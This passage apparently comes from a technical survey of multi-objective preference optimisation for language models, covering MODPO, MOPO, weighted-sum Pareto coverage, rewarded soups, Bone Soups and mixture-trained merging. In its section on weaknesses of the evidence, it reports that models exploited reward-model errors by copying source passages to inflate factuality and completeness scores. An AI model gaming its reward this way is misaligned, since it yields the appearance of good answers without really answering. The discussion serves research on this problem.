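Under Bradley–Terry, a person finds answer $a$ more helpful than answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_1(x,a) - r_1(x,b))$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, just as it does in DPO. Write $\Delta$ for the log-ratio gap, which is positive when training has moved the model towards $a$ and negative when it has moved the model towards $b$:

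$$\Delta_{\mathbf{w}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}$$

The probability becomes

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\Delta_{\mathbf{w}} - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,a) - r_2(x,b)\big)\right)$$

To get a loss, put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, and the reward model's estimate $\hat r_2$ in place of the true harmlessness reward. Then ask the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

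$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\Delta_\theta - m\right)\right], \qquad m = \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(\hat r_2(x,y_w) - \hat r_2(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ compares the preferred answer $y_w$ with the rejected answer $y_l$, and $m$ is the *margin*. With more objectives, the margin sums their reward gaps, each multiplied by $w_i/w_1$. When helpfulness has all the weight, the margin disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss. MODPO takes two more lines of code than DPO.

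Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting a margin doesn't limit which rewards the model can represent. For any reward $r$ and any fixed function $g$, the closed form applies to the sum $r + g$, so some model's log-ratio matches that sum up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting $g$ then recovers $r$ up to the same constant. The equivalence with MORLHF still depends on DPO's assumptions and also requires accurate margin reward models.

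### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the two weights are 0.5 each. Answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B on helpfulness but 2 points lower on harmlessness. People who judge only helpfulness prefer A 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

For A over B, the margin is $(0.5/0.5) \times (-2) = -2$. The model's prediction of how often people find A more helpful is $\sigma(0.2\,\Delta + 2)$. At the start of training $\Delta = 0$ and the prediction is 88%, which is too high. Training lowers $\Delta$ until the prediction reaches 73%:

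$$0.2\,\Delta + 2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = -5$$

So the trained model is more likely to give B, the safer answer, even though most of the people in the dataset preferred A. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model gives B about 148 times as often as A.

The closed form gives the same result. The weighted reward gap is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives $-5$.

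Other weightings of the same pair work out as follows:

| Weight on helpfulness | Multiplier $\beta/w_1$ | Margin | Final $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | −0.5 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −2 | −5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −8 | −14 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −198 | −19.7 |

The example assumes many judgements of the same pair. Most datasets have only one per pair, and training on a single vote for A would keep pushing $\Delta$ upwards, though more and more weakly. In practice the model has to learn the 73% from similar pairs.

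### What developers can reuse

MODPO has two stages:

1. Train a reward model for every objective except the one whose comparisons the language model will learn from.
2. Choose a weighting and train a language model on those comparisons with the MODPO loss. Start again from the reference model for each new weighting.

In MODPO, only the reward models are modular. Developers train or download each one once and reuse it for every weighting. But to benefit from a better harmlessness reward model, they have to retrain every language model that gives harmlessness some weight. Adding a new objective also requires retraining.

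*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains why one language model can't serve several weightings. When $\beta$ is small, the trained model puts nearly all its probability on the answers that are best for its own weighting. If another weighting favours different answers, the model does worse under that weighting than a system that applies the new weights when choosing among answers. In the worked example, the model trained with equal weights chooses A over B less than 1% of the time, so it would be a very poor fit for someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8.

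In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on harmlessness comparisons with DPO and used its log-ratios as the harmlessness reward. The same language model also served as the finished model for a helpfulness weight of zero. They got similar results with a conventional reward model, and also when they swapped the roles of the two datasets.

MODPO works even when none of the objectives has comparisons. Developers can label pairs of answers at random and put all the real objectives into the margin. Random labels favour neither answer, so minimising the loss trains the language model to make $\beta\Delta$ equal the gap in the reward models' weighted scores.

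### Results on safety and question answering

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on models with seven billion parameters, training LoRA adapters on eight A100 GPUs. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, the dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and six weightings in steps of 0.2. They compared MODPO with four other methods:

- MORLHF, with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm.
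- DPO soups, which trains one model on each dataset with DPO and averages their parameters according to the weighting.
- DPO loss weighting, which trains one model on both datasets and multiplies each dataset's loss by its weight.
- Best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. They used 64 or 128 answers for each prompt.

In the synthetic version of the experiment, two public reward models relabelled all the comparisons and later scored the results. This removes the noise of human judgement and gives a known standard to test against. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to optimise with reinforcement learning because a refusal is enough to score well. MODPO's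 lead was larger at $\beta = 0.5$, but its models had also moved a little further from the reference model.

MODPO also beat DPO soups and loss weighting at both settings. Zhou and colleagues partly blame loss weighting's result on having to learn two noisy sets of preferences at once. But even with perfect data, loss weighting has a different target, because it averages the probabilities, while MODPO and MORLHF average the rewards. In the worked example, people prefer A 73% of the time on helpfulness and 12% of the time on harmlessness. With equal weights, loss weighting fits the average of the two, 43%, which gives $\Delta = -3$ instead of $-5$.

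With the real human comparisons, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, comparing each model's answers with those of the starting model. MODPO again had the better front. In one sample, the prompt asked for the home address of the Secretary of State. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model named Mike Pompeo and gave a street address in Kansas City. With a helpfulness weight of 0.4, it gave an office address in Sacramento and a link to the California Secretary of State's website, and at 0.1 it declined.

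An intermediate weighting doesn't always give a sensible compromise. When a user asked how to sell drugs, the model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 said it couldn't teach this because it was illegal, then gave advice on doing it more successfully, including researching which drugs were in demand.

The second task was long-form question answering from Wikipedia passages. The dataset records which answers people preferred overall and labels irrelevant, incorrect and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference with relevance, factuality and completeness in turn. They skipped the first stage because reward models for those three qualities were already public.

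MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs at a similar distance from the reference model, with larger leads for relevance and factuality. The reward models for those two give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining these abrupt scores with a continuous one makes reinforcement learning noisier. Best-of-*n* scored far higher than either method, but Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because the same reward models selected and scored its answers.

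They also ran a smaller test with three objectives, using weights in steps of a third. MODPO's fronts dominated MORLHF's there as well.

| GPU hours to train one language model | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

MODPO therefore uses about three and a half times less compute per model, mostly because it doesn't generate answers during training. Both methods still need one run for every weighting, so the compute for a whole front grows in proportion to the number of weightings.

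### Weaknesses of the evidence

All the scores come from automatic raters. This matters most in question answering, where reward models used in training also graded the results, so a model that exploited their errors would have scored higher. The samples suggest this happened. With a high weight on factuality or completeness, the model sometimes copied out the source passages, which avoids mistakes and omissions without really answering the question. Zhou and colleagues dropped completeness from one of their three-objective tests because copying improved both completeness and factuality.

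The experiments also use at most three objectives and don't cover mathematics or multi-turn conversations. None of them measures general ability before and after training. There is good evidence that MODPO takes less compute to train, but no evidence that it reduces the alignment tax. In most comparisons, its models moved about as far from the reference model as MORLHF's did, so there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller tax. MODPO is also a baseline for later methods such as OrthAlign.

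Another weakness is that the loss becomes unstable as the weight on the comparison dataset approaches zero, because it divides by that weight. At a weight of 0.01, a single comparison can push $\Delta$ up to 100 times as hard as in DPO. An error of 0.1 in the reward model's harmlessness gap changes the margin by 9.9, which outweighs anything the helpfulness comparisons could contribute. Most comparisons then have either almost no effect or a very large one. Zhou and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps and should reduce this problem, and they report training as stable as DPO's. But their smallest nonzero weights were 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for the pairs in question answering, so the main experiments didn't test the smaller nonzero weights where instability is most likely.

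Two variations in the MODPO paper can avoid this problem. If developers have comparisons for both objectives, they can always train on the dataset with the larger weight, so they never divide by less than 0.5. They can instead use random labels and keep every real objective in the margin, which avoids dividing by a small weight.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

MODPO and MORLHF maximise a weighted sum, so both face the objection that weighted sums miss trade-offs where the Pareto front bends inwards. Lu and colleagues also raise this objection against methods that merge models with fixed weights. *ParetoHqD* (2025) adds that when the whole front bends inwards, only its two endpoints maximise a weighted sum.

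The objection is correct if the model must give one fixed answer to each prompt. If the only possible answers scored (9, 2), (2, 8) and (4, 4), like models A, B and C in the earlier example, no weighting would select the third.

Language models don't have to give one fixed answer, because they choose their words at random from a probability distribution. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward of model $\pi$ on objective $i$, and suppose a new model follows $\pi_a$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise. Then

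$$J_i\big(t\,\pi_a + (1-t)\,\pi_b\big) = t\,J_i(\pi_a) + (1-t)\,J_i(\pi_b)$$

So if two combinations of average scores are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too, which makes the set of achievable scores convex. The outer edge of a convex set can't bend inwards, so for every point on the Pareto front there is some weighting at which no other point scores higher. In the example, a coin flip between (9, 2) and (2, 8) beats (4, 4) on both objectives. That point is therefore no longer on the front, and it doesn't matter that no weighting selects it.

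A single language model can represent such a mix by beginning half its answers with a refusal and half with useful advice, then continuing from what it has already written. The argument still holds with the penalty for diverging from the reference model, because a mixture's divergence is never more than the average of the two separate divergences. A mixture therefore does at least as well as the straight line.

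Researchers knew this well before people applied it to language models. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that policies found with linear weights are enough whenever randomised policies are allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that little randomness is needed in the decision problems it studies, because a mix of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough for $K$ objectives, even when the user combines the objectives nonlinearly. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, accept the result for randomised policies and give a counterexample for deterministic ones.

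*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for language models. Weighted sums recover the entire front if the model can represent every distribution over answers and training reaches the best possible model for each weighting. The paper describes both assumptions as easy to satisfy. The first is plausible, at least roughly, for a large model, but the second is much harder to accept because training on a few thousand noisy comparisons doesn't guarantee finding the optimum.

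The convexity argument applies to probabilities, but training changes parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their probabilities, and a small adapter may be unable to represent a mixture of two models even if it can represent each one separately. The front of scores that trained networks reach can therefore bend inwards. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that another convexity-based guarantee doesn't carry over directly to neural networks trained with approximate value estimates.

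Even when every point on the front can be reached with some weighting, the right weighting can be hard to find. Suppose the reference model gives the (9, 2) and (2, 8) answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. The trained model gives the helpful answer 0.03% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.4, and 99.3% of the time at 0.5. A developer who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would see only the two extremes and might easily conclude that the front bends inwards. At $\beta = 1$, the same two weights give 31% and 62%.

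Qiu and colleagues criticise weighted sums with randomised policies mainly for this lack of control. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimises the largest result. With fixed answers, equal weights and an ideal of (9, 8), this selects (4, 4), the answer that no weighted sum could reach. *SURF* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights so that repeated runs give more evenly spaced points.

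Zhou and colleagues' experiments can't show how much of the front a trained model misses, because nobody knows the true front for their tasks, and MORLHF, the strongest training method they compare against, uses the same weighted sum.

### MOPO: minimum scores instead of weights

Constraints are the main alternative to weights. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose MOPO, which maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above a minimum. They ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user. A minimum, such as winning at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons, is easier to interpret.

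MOPO works with these win rates instead of rewards. If $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answers in the dataset, the problem for two objectives is

$$\max_{\pi}\; P_1(\pi \text{ beats } \mu) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_2(\pi \text{ beats } \mu) \ge b$$

where $b$ is the minimum and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The usual way to solve a problem like this is to attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the model is below the minimum and lowers it when there is room to spare. For a given $\lambda$, the best model is

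$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_1(y) + \lambda\, p_2(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer from $\mu$ on objective $i$. This is a weighted sum again. If $\lambda$ settles at 1.5, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 once they are rescaled to add up to one. In the ideal problem, then, MOPO can't reach any trade-off that a weighted sum of the same win rates would miss. Its advantage is that the developer names the result and the algorithm finds the weights.

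Using win rates can change how models rank, however. For example, one model's answers might always score 1 above the opponent's, while another's match the opponent's score half the time and beat it by 2 the rest of the time. Their average rewards are equal, but the first wins 73% of comparisons and the second 69%. Leaving aside the KL penalty, MODPO's objective would rank them equally, while MOPO's would rank the consistent one higher.

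The doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses a small artificial problem to argue that weighted sums miss much of the Pareto front. Prompts $x$ and answers $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The thesis trains DPO models on several kinds of data, including comparisons labelled with a weighted sum, and compares them with a constrained method that picks the single best $y$ meeting a minimum. The constrained method comes close to the front, but the DPO models don't.

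The problem supports that claim less than it seems to. In its first version, the rewards are $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$. For any prompt $x$, the best trade-offs are the answers $y$ from 0 to 0.25, and varying the weights reaches all of them. For instance, equal weights select an answer of about 0.15. If the trained models missed these points, the cause was the training or the use of too few weightings.

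In the second version, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. The front for single answers does bend inwards, and a weighted sum selects only $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. The constrained method finds the best single answer, but randomising between the two extremes beats it. For the prompt $x = 0$, the answer 0.5 scores (0.25, −0.41), while choosing 0 or 1 by coin flip averages (0.5, −0.35), which is better on both rewards.

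Unlike the ideal problem, the full MOPO algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the secondary win rates, because estimates from a limited dataset may be too high. It also resets the minimum at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved, because developers rarely know a suitable minimum in advance. These resets lose some of the clarity that made a minimum attractive. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model drops to the minimum each time, the minimum could fall by a tenth at every reset.

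The algorithm also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. Agnihotri and colleagues report that this makes training more stable. But the penalty then no longer limits the total distance from the original model, so it offers less protection against an alignment tax.

In a comparison of MOPO, MODPO and other methods on five open models, MOPO usually scored higher than MODPO on both objectives. Zephyr-7B-β was also trained on three objectives at once. The table shows normalised rewards. PARM takes the user's weighting as an input, and "DPO on agreed pairs" trains only on comparisons where the objectives favour the same answer.

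| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on agreed pairs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat MODPO on all three objectives, though PARM did better than MOPO on harmlessness. MODPO did surprisingly poorly, scoring below even DPO on agreed pairs, which discards every comparison involving a trade-off. The table gives one point for each method instead of a Pareto front, and it doesn't show how far each model moved from its starting point. Since MOPO keeps updating its reference model, some of its lead may come from moving further.

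MOPO is also less modular than MODPO. It learns directly from the comparisons for every objective, so it has no separate reward models to reuse, and a developer who wants a different minimum has to retrain.

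## Rewarded soups: averaging the weights of specialists

MODPO still needs a new training run for every weighting. Rame and colleagues avoid this with rewarded soups, which merge specialists, each trained on one reward. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages the weights of several models trained for the same purpose with different settings.

### How the method works

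The method has three steps:

1. Take one model that already follows instructions and fine-tune a separate copy of it on each reward. With $n$ rewards, this gives $n$ specialists, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$.
2. Average the specialists parameter by parameter: $\theta_\lambda = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \dots + \lambda_n\theta_n$. The merging coefficients $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one.
3. Choose the coefficients after finding out what the user wants. The developer can set them equal to the user's weighting, or try several sets on validation prompts and keep the best.

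The merged model is a single network of the usual size, so it runs as fast as one specialist. Two objectives require two training runs, however many weightings users ask for. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, the two runs took 18.53 GPU hours, less than a fifth of what MORLHF needed for eleven weightings.

Rewarded soups are also more modular than MODPO. A developer with a better harmlessness reward model has to retrain only the harmlessness specialist, and can add a new objective by training one more specialist. Personalised soups, a related method, merge specialists in the same way to suit individual users.

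### Linear connectivity and Pareto optimality

Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Rame and colleagues therefore base the method on two working hypotheses, which they test by experiment. Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average reward of model $\theta$ on objective $k$.

*Linear connectivity* means that a merged model scores at least as well on every objective as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores:

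$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i) \qquad \text{for every objective } k \text{ and all coefficients } \lambda$$

*Pareto optimality* means that the merged models cover the whole front. For every model $\theta^*$ on the Pareto front, some choice of coefficients does equally well:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) = R_k(\theta^*) \qquad \text{for every objective } k$$

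Pareto optimality is a much harder test for a merged model than linear connectivity, because it compares the model with every model that the same training procedure could have produced, not only with the specialists it was merged from.

Connectivity depends on the shared starting point. Networks trained from scratch usually end up too far apart to average, while fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to stay close. When networks are close, averaging their parameters gives almost the same predictions as averaging their predictions, and the difference shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks. However, *Self-Soupervision*, a 2026 paper on merging image models, notes that there are few known cases of connectivity even among networks with a shared start.

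If the loss is shaped like a bowl around the specialists, connectivity follows. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* analyses this case with a quadratic loss and shows that the merged model's loss is never higher than the weighted average of the specialists' losses. The improvement over that average is larger when the specialists are further apart in directions where the loss curves steeply.

### Why connectivity isn't enough

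A model with just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows how connectivity can hold while Pareto optimality fails. Suppose the losses on two objectives are

$$L_1 = (x-1)^2 + 9(y-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 9x^2 + y^2$$

A lower loss is better, so each reward is the negative of the loss. The specialists are at the minimums of the two bowl-shaped losses, (1, 1) and (0, 0).

| Model | $(x, y)$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
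| Specialist for objective 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Specialist for objective 2 | (0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Equal average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best model for equal weights | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The specialists' losses on each objective average 5, and the merged model's loss is 2.5, so it easily passes the connectivity test. It also passes with every other pair of coefficients. But the model at (0.1, 0.9) has a loss of only 0.9 on each objective, so it dominates the equal average.

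$L_1$ depends mostly on $y$ and $L_2$ mostly on $x$, so a good compromise sets $y$ close to its best value for objective 1 and $x$ close to its best value for objective 2. But merging uses the same proportions for both parameters, so it can only produce points where $x = y$. Every point on that line except the two specialists is dominated.

Checking only whether the merged models lie above the straight line between the specialists would therefore miss this failure. Researchers also need to compare the merged models with models trained directly on the weighted sum.

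### What the theory proves

Rame and colleagues prove two results for quadratic rewards, assuming that each specialist has maximized its own reward. Quadratics are a reasonable approximation when the specialists stay close together.

The simpler result assumes that each reward curves equally in every direction, though some rewards may curve more steeply than others. The best model for any weighting of the rewards is then a merged model, with coefficients proportional to $w_i\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the curvature of reward $i$. If two rewards have equal weights and curvatures of 1 and 4, the right coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Using the reward weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as the coefficients would miss the best model.

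The other result allows different curvatures for different parameters, as in the example, but covers only two rewards. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any parameter. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which each specialist beats the other on its own reward, assuming this is the same for both. If $w$ is the weight on one of the objectives, the best merged model falls short of the best possible weighted reward by at most

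$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2 + M}\;\Delta$$

In the example, $M = 9$, $\Delta = 10$ and $w = 0.5$, so the limit is 1.6, exactly the gap between 2.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the limit is about 3% of $\Delta$ when $M = 2$ and 17% when $M = 10$. When $M = 1$, the gap disappears.

The proof works out the ideal proportions for each parameter separately. In the example, the best model takes 10% of its $x$ and 90% of its $y$ from the specialist for objective 1, while a soup has to take 50% of each. The more the ideal proportions vary between parameters, the further a soup falls short of the best model.

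These results explain when soups should work, but they don't guarantee that real networks meet the conditions. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that connectivity has been observed in experiments but theory doesn't fully guarantee it.

### Results on LLaMA-7B

In their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They then trained LoRA adapters with PPO, changing only the reward between runs. For summarisation, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source.

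The two specialists wrote different summaries. Given a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires, the completeness specialist mentioned the killings, the suspicions and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The faithfulness specialist wrote only, "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merged models wrote fluent summaries that fell between these two. Their perplexity, which uses another language model's predictions to measure how natural the text is, also fell between the specialists' values.

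The table compares the fronts on two summarisation datasets. Here the hypervolume measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Rewarded soups | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

MORLHF did about 8% better than the soups on the news stories, and the soups did about 1% better on the Reddit posts. This is a good result for the soups, since they needed only two training runs. On question answering, film reviews and an assistant task, Rame and colleagues compared the soups with a single MORLHF model trained with the rewards weighted equally. The soups' fronts passed through or near that model's scores.

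They also trained four assistant specialists on four reward models and averaged them equally. They report that the merged model balanced all four scores, which suggests the method can handle more than two rewards. But all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so the test provides little evidence about objectives that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The answers in the LLaMA experiments were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which is too short for most assistant tasks.

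None of these tests measured general ability before and after training, so they don't show whether soups reduce the alignment tax. Perplexity can reveal garbled text, but not a loss of mathematical skill or calibration.

### When rewards conflict

Rame and colleagues found that soups did best when the rewards were similar. With two reward models for the attractiveness of images, a soup of image generators beat MORLHF. When they added a reward for avoiding unsafe images, MORLHF beat the soup. They suspect this was because the safety model gave higher scores to lower-quality images, which put it in direct conflict with the other two.

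An image-captioning experiment gave more direct evidence against strict Pareto optimality. The soup's front improved when it also included a model trained on the equal-weight sum of two rewards, which could not have happened if the original soup had already covered the true Pareto front.

Later comparisons of rewarded soups with MORLHF on language models are mixed. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) rescales each objective from 0 to 1 and reports the weighted sum. On an assistant task with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on humour, MORLHF scored 0.83 and rewarded soups scored 0.68. On a summarisation task with the same two weights, MORLHF scored 0.57 and rewarded soups scored 0.62.

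However, the MORLHF runs in that comparison seem unreliable. With all the weight on one objective, MORLHF and a specialist have the same training goal and should score about the same. But on another task, MORLHF scored 0.65 with that weighting, while the specialist scored 0.96.

Soups can also cover the front unevenly. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports that five of seven soups were on the front, more than for its own method. But the gaps between the soups varied far more, with a spacing score of 0.0865 against 0.0024, where lower means more even. A user who adjusts the weighting in equal steps may therefore see almost no change at one step and a large change at the next.

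### Bone Soups: specialists trained on reward mixtures

Rame and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches by training a few models on weighted sums of the rewards and then merging them. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a full method. Each specialist trains on all $n$ rewards, with a larger weight $q$ on its main reward and a weight of $(1-q)/(n-1)$ on each of the others.

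In the quadratic example, two specialists trained with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are at about (0.31, 0.97) and (0.03, 0.69). Averaging them equally gives a loss of 0.95 on each objective, compared with 2.5 for the original soup. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.90, almost exactly the best possible. Specialists trained on mixtures start closer to the front, so the line between them also stays closer to it.

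The user's weighting no longer gives the right merging coefficients, because each specialist already represents a compromise. If column $i$ of a matrix $B$ holds the reward shares for specialist $i$, then the coefficients have to satisfy $B\lambda = \mathbf{w}$. For two objectives the solution is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{w_1 - (1-q)}{2q - 1}, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 - \lambda_1$$

With $q = 0.6$, a user who gives objective 1 a weight of 0.6 gets the first specialist unchanged. A user who gives objective 1 all the weight gets a model with coefficients of 3 and −2, which extrapolates well beyond the two specialists. In the quadratic example, that model loses 0.56 on objective 1, where an ordinary specialist would lose nothing. The method improves the middle of the front but can make its ends worse.

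To choose $q$, Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in short runs, each a fifth of the full length, and kept the value with the best hypervolume. These trials can increase training compute by up to 60%.

They tested LLaMA-2-7B as an assistant and a summariser, and a smaller model, T5-large, on long-form question answering. Higher hypervolumes are better here.

| Task | Objectives | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
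|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant | Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Summaries | Faithfulness, general preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Question answering | Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Question answering | Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Question answering | Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soups won on all six pairs. On summaries, a conditioned model did better than Bone Soups, with 1.23, but it followed changes in the weighting less reliably. Xie and colleagues also moved their merged models further from the reference model, in the direction training had already taken them. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so reward mixtures may not explain all of Bone Soups' lead there.

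The exact mixture of rewards seems to matter less than using a mixture at all. Xie and colleagues tested eight other sets of reward shares for the question-answering task, and all eight beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives. The choice of merging coefficients matters more. When they used the user's weighting directly as the coefficients for merging the new specialists, the result was worse than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better on the other two pairs.

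Training on several rewards was also more stable. A specialist trained on factuality alone moved away from the reference model so quickly that training had to stop early. A model trained on a mixture of rewards ended up with a higher factuality score, even though factuality had less weight in its training. Xie and colleagues suggest that the reward models correct one another's errors.

However, Bone Soups are less modular than rewarded soups. Every specialist depends on every reward model, so replacing one reward model or adding an objective means retraining all the specialists. Bone Soups still need far fewer training runs than MORLHF.

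### What keeps specialists mergeable

Training on mixtures of the rewards helps when linear mode connectivity holds but the averaged models fall short of the Pareto front. Merging can fail more seriously when the specialists' weights move so far apart that connectivity breaks down.

Longer training is one possible cause. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks as training went from 256 to 2,048 steps, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every merging method tested. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) confirms this for plain averaging, but found that TIES, a merging method that drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, did better with longer training.

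Rame and colleagues saw no such problem when they doubled the training time for news summaries and captions. Their specialists were all trained on the same task with different rewards, which may have kept them closer together than specialists trained on different tasks.

The training method may matter too. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) merged adapters trained on mathematics with different methods. Several could be averaged smoothly, but the loss rose sharply as the weights moved toward those of a model trained with DPO. Part of that rise comes from the measure, which penalises the DPO model for writing longer solutions before its final answer.

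Averaging works better when the base model has had more pretraining. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, trained copies of a one-billion-parameter model on different domains and averaged their weights. When the base model had been pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the averaged models scored below the straight line between the specialists' scores, so connectivity failed. With 4 trillion tokens, they scored above it. Even then, models trained on a mixture of the data did better than the merged ones, as the quadratic example would predict.

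### Mixture-Trained Merging

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, apply a similar remedy to supervised fine-tuning. They mix the training data instead of the rewards, and aim for one model that is good at everything rather than a range of trade-offs.

They first trained separate specialists for mathematics and code from Qwen3-4B-Base, then merged them by averaging their weights. As the code specialist's share of the merged model grew, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85% to below 50%. No merged model matched both specialists.

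That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the code specialist scored only about 54% on MATH-500 by itself, so accuracy was bound to fall as its share increased. When Kim and colleagues merged three specialists and searched for the best proportions, plain averaging scored 83.1%, close to the mathematics specialist's 84.4%. Better evidence comes from testing three-way merges across the whole range of proportions. Merges of pure specialists were accurate only when the proportions strongly favored the relevant specialist, while merges of specialists trained on mixtures stayed accurate across much more of the range.

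Merging failed more clearly when the specialists differed in how they answered. Kim and colleagues trained one specialist to give short, direct answers and another to reason at length first. They wanted the merged model to switch between these modes on request, but its answers were of similar length in both modes, short or long depending on which specialist had the larger share of the average. When each specialist trained on 70% of its own data and 30% of the other's, the merged model kept the two modes separate.

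The full method finds these data mixtures over several rounds:

1. Train one specialist for each objective, starting from the current shared model. In the first round, each uses only its own data.
2. Merge the specialists in many different proportions and test every merged model on all the objectives.
3. Make the merged model with the highest average score the shared starting point for the next round.
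4. For each objective, find the merged model that does best on it without falling below a set score on the others. Use its proportions to mix the data for that objective's next specialist.

Suppose the best merged model for mathematics, among those still good enough at code, is 70% mathematics specialist and 30% code specialist. The next mathematics specialist then trains on 70% mathematics data and 30% code data. In later rounds the specialists already have mixed data, so the new mixture is a weighted average of the old ones:

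$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\, p_j$$

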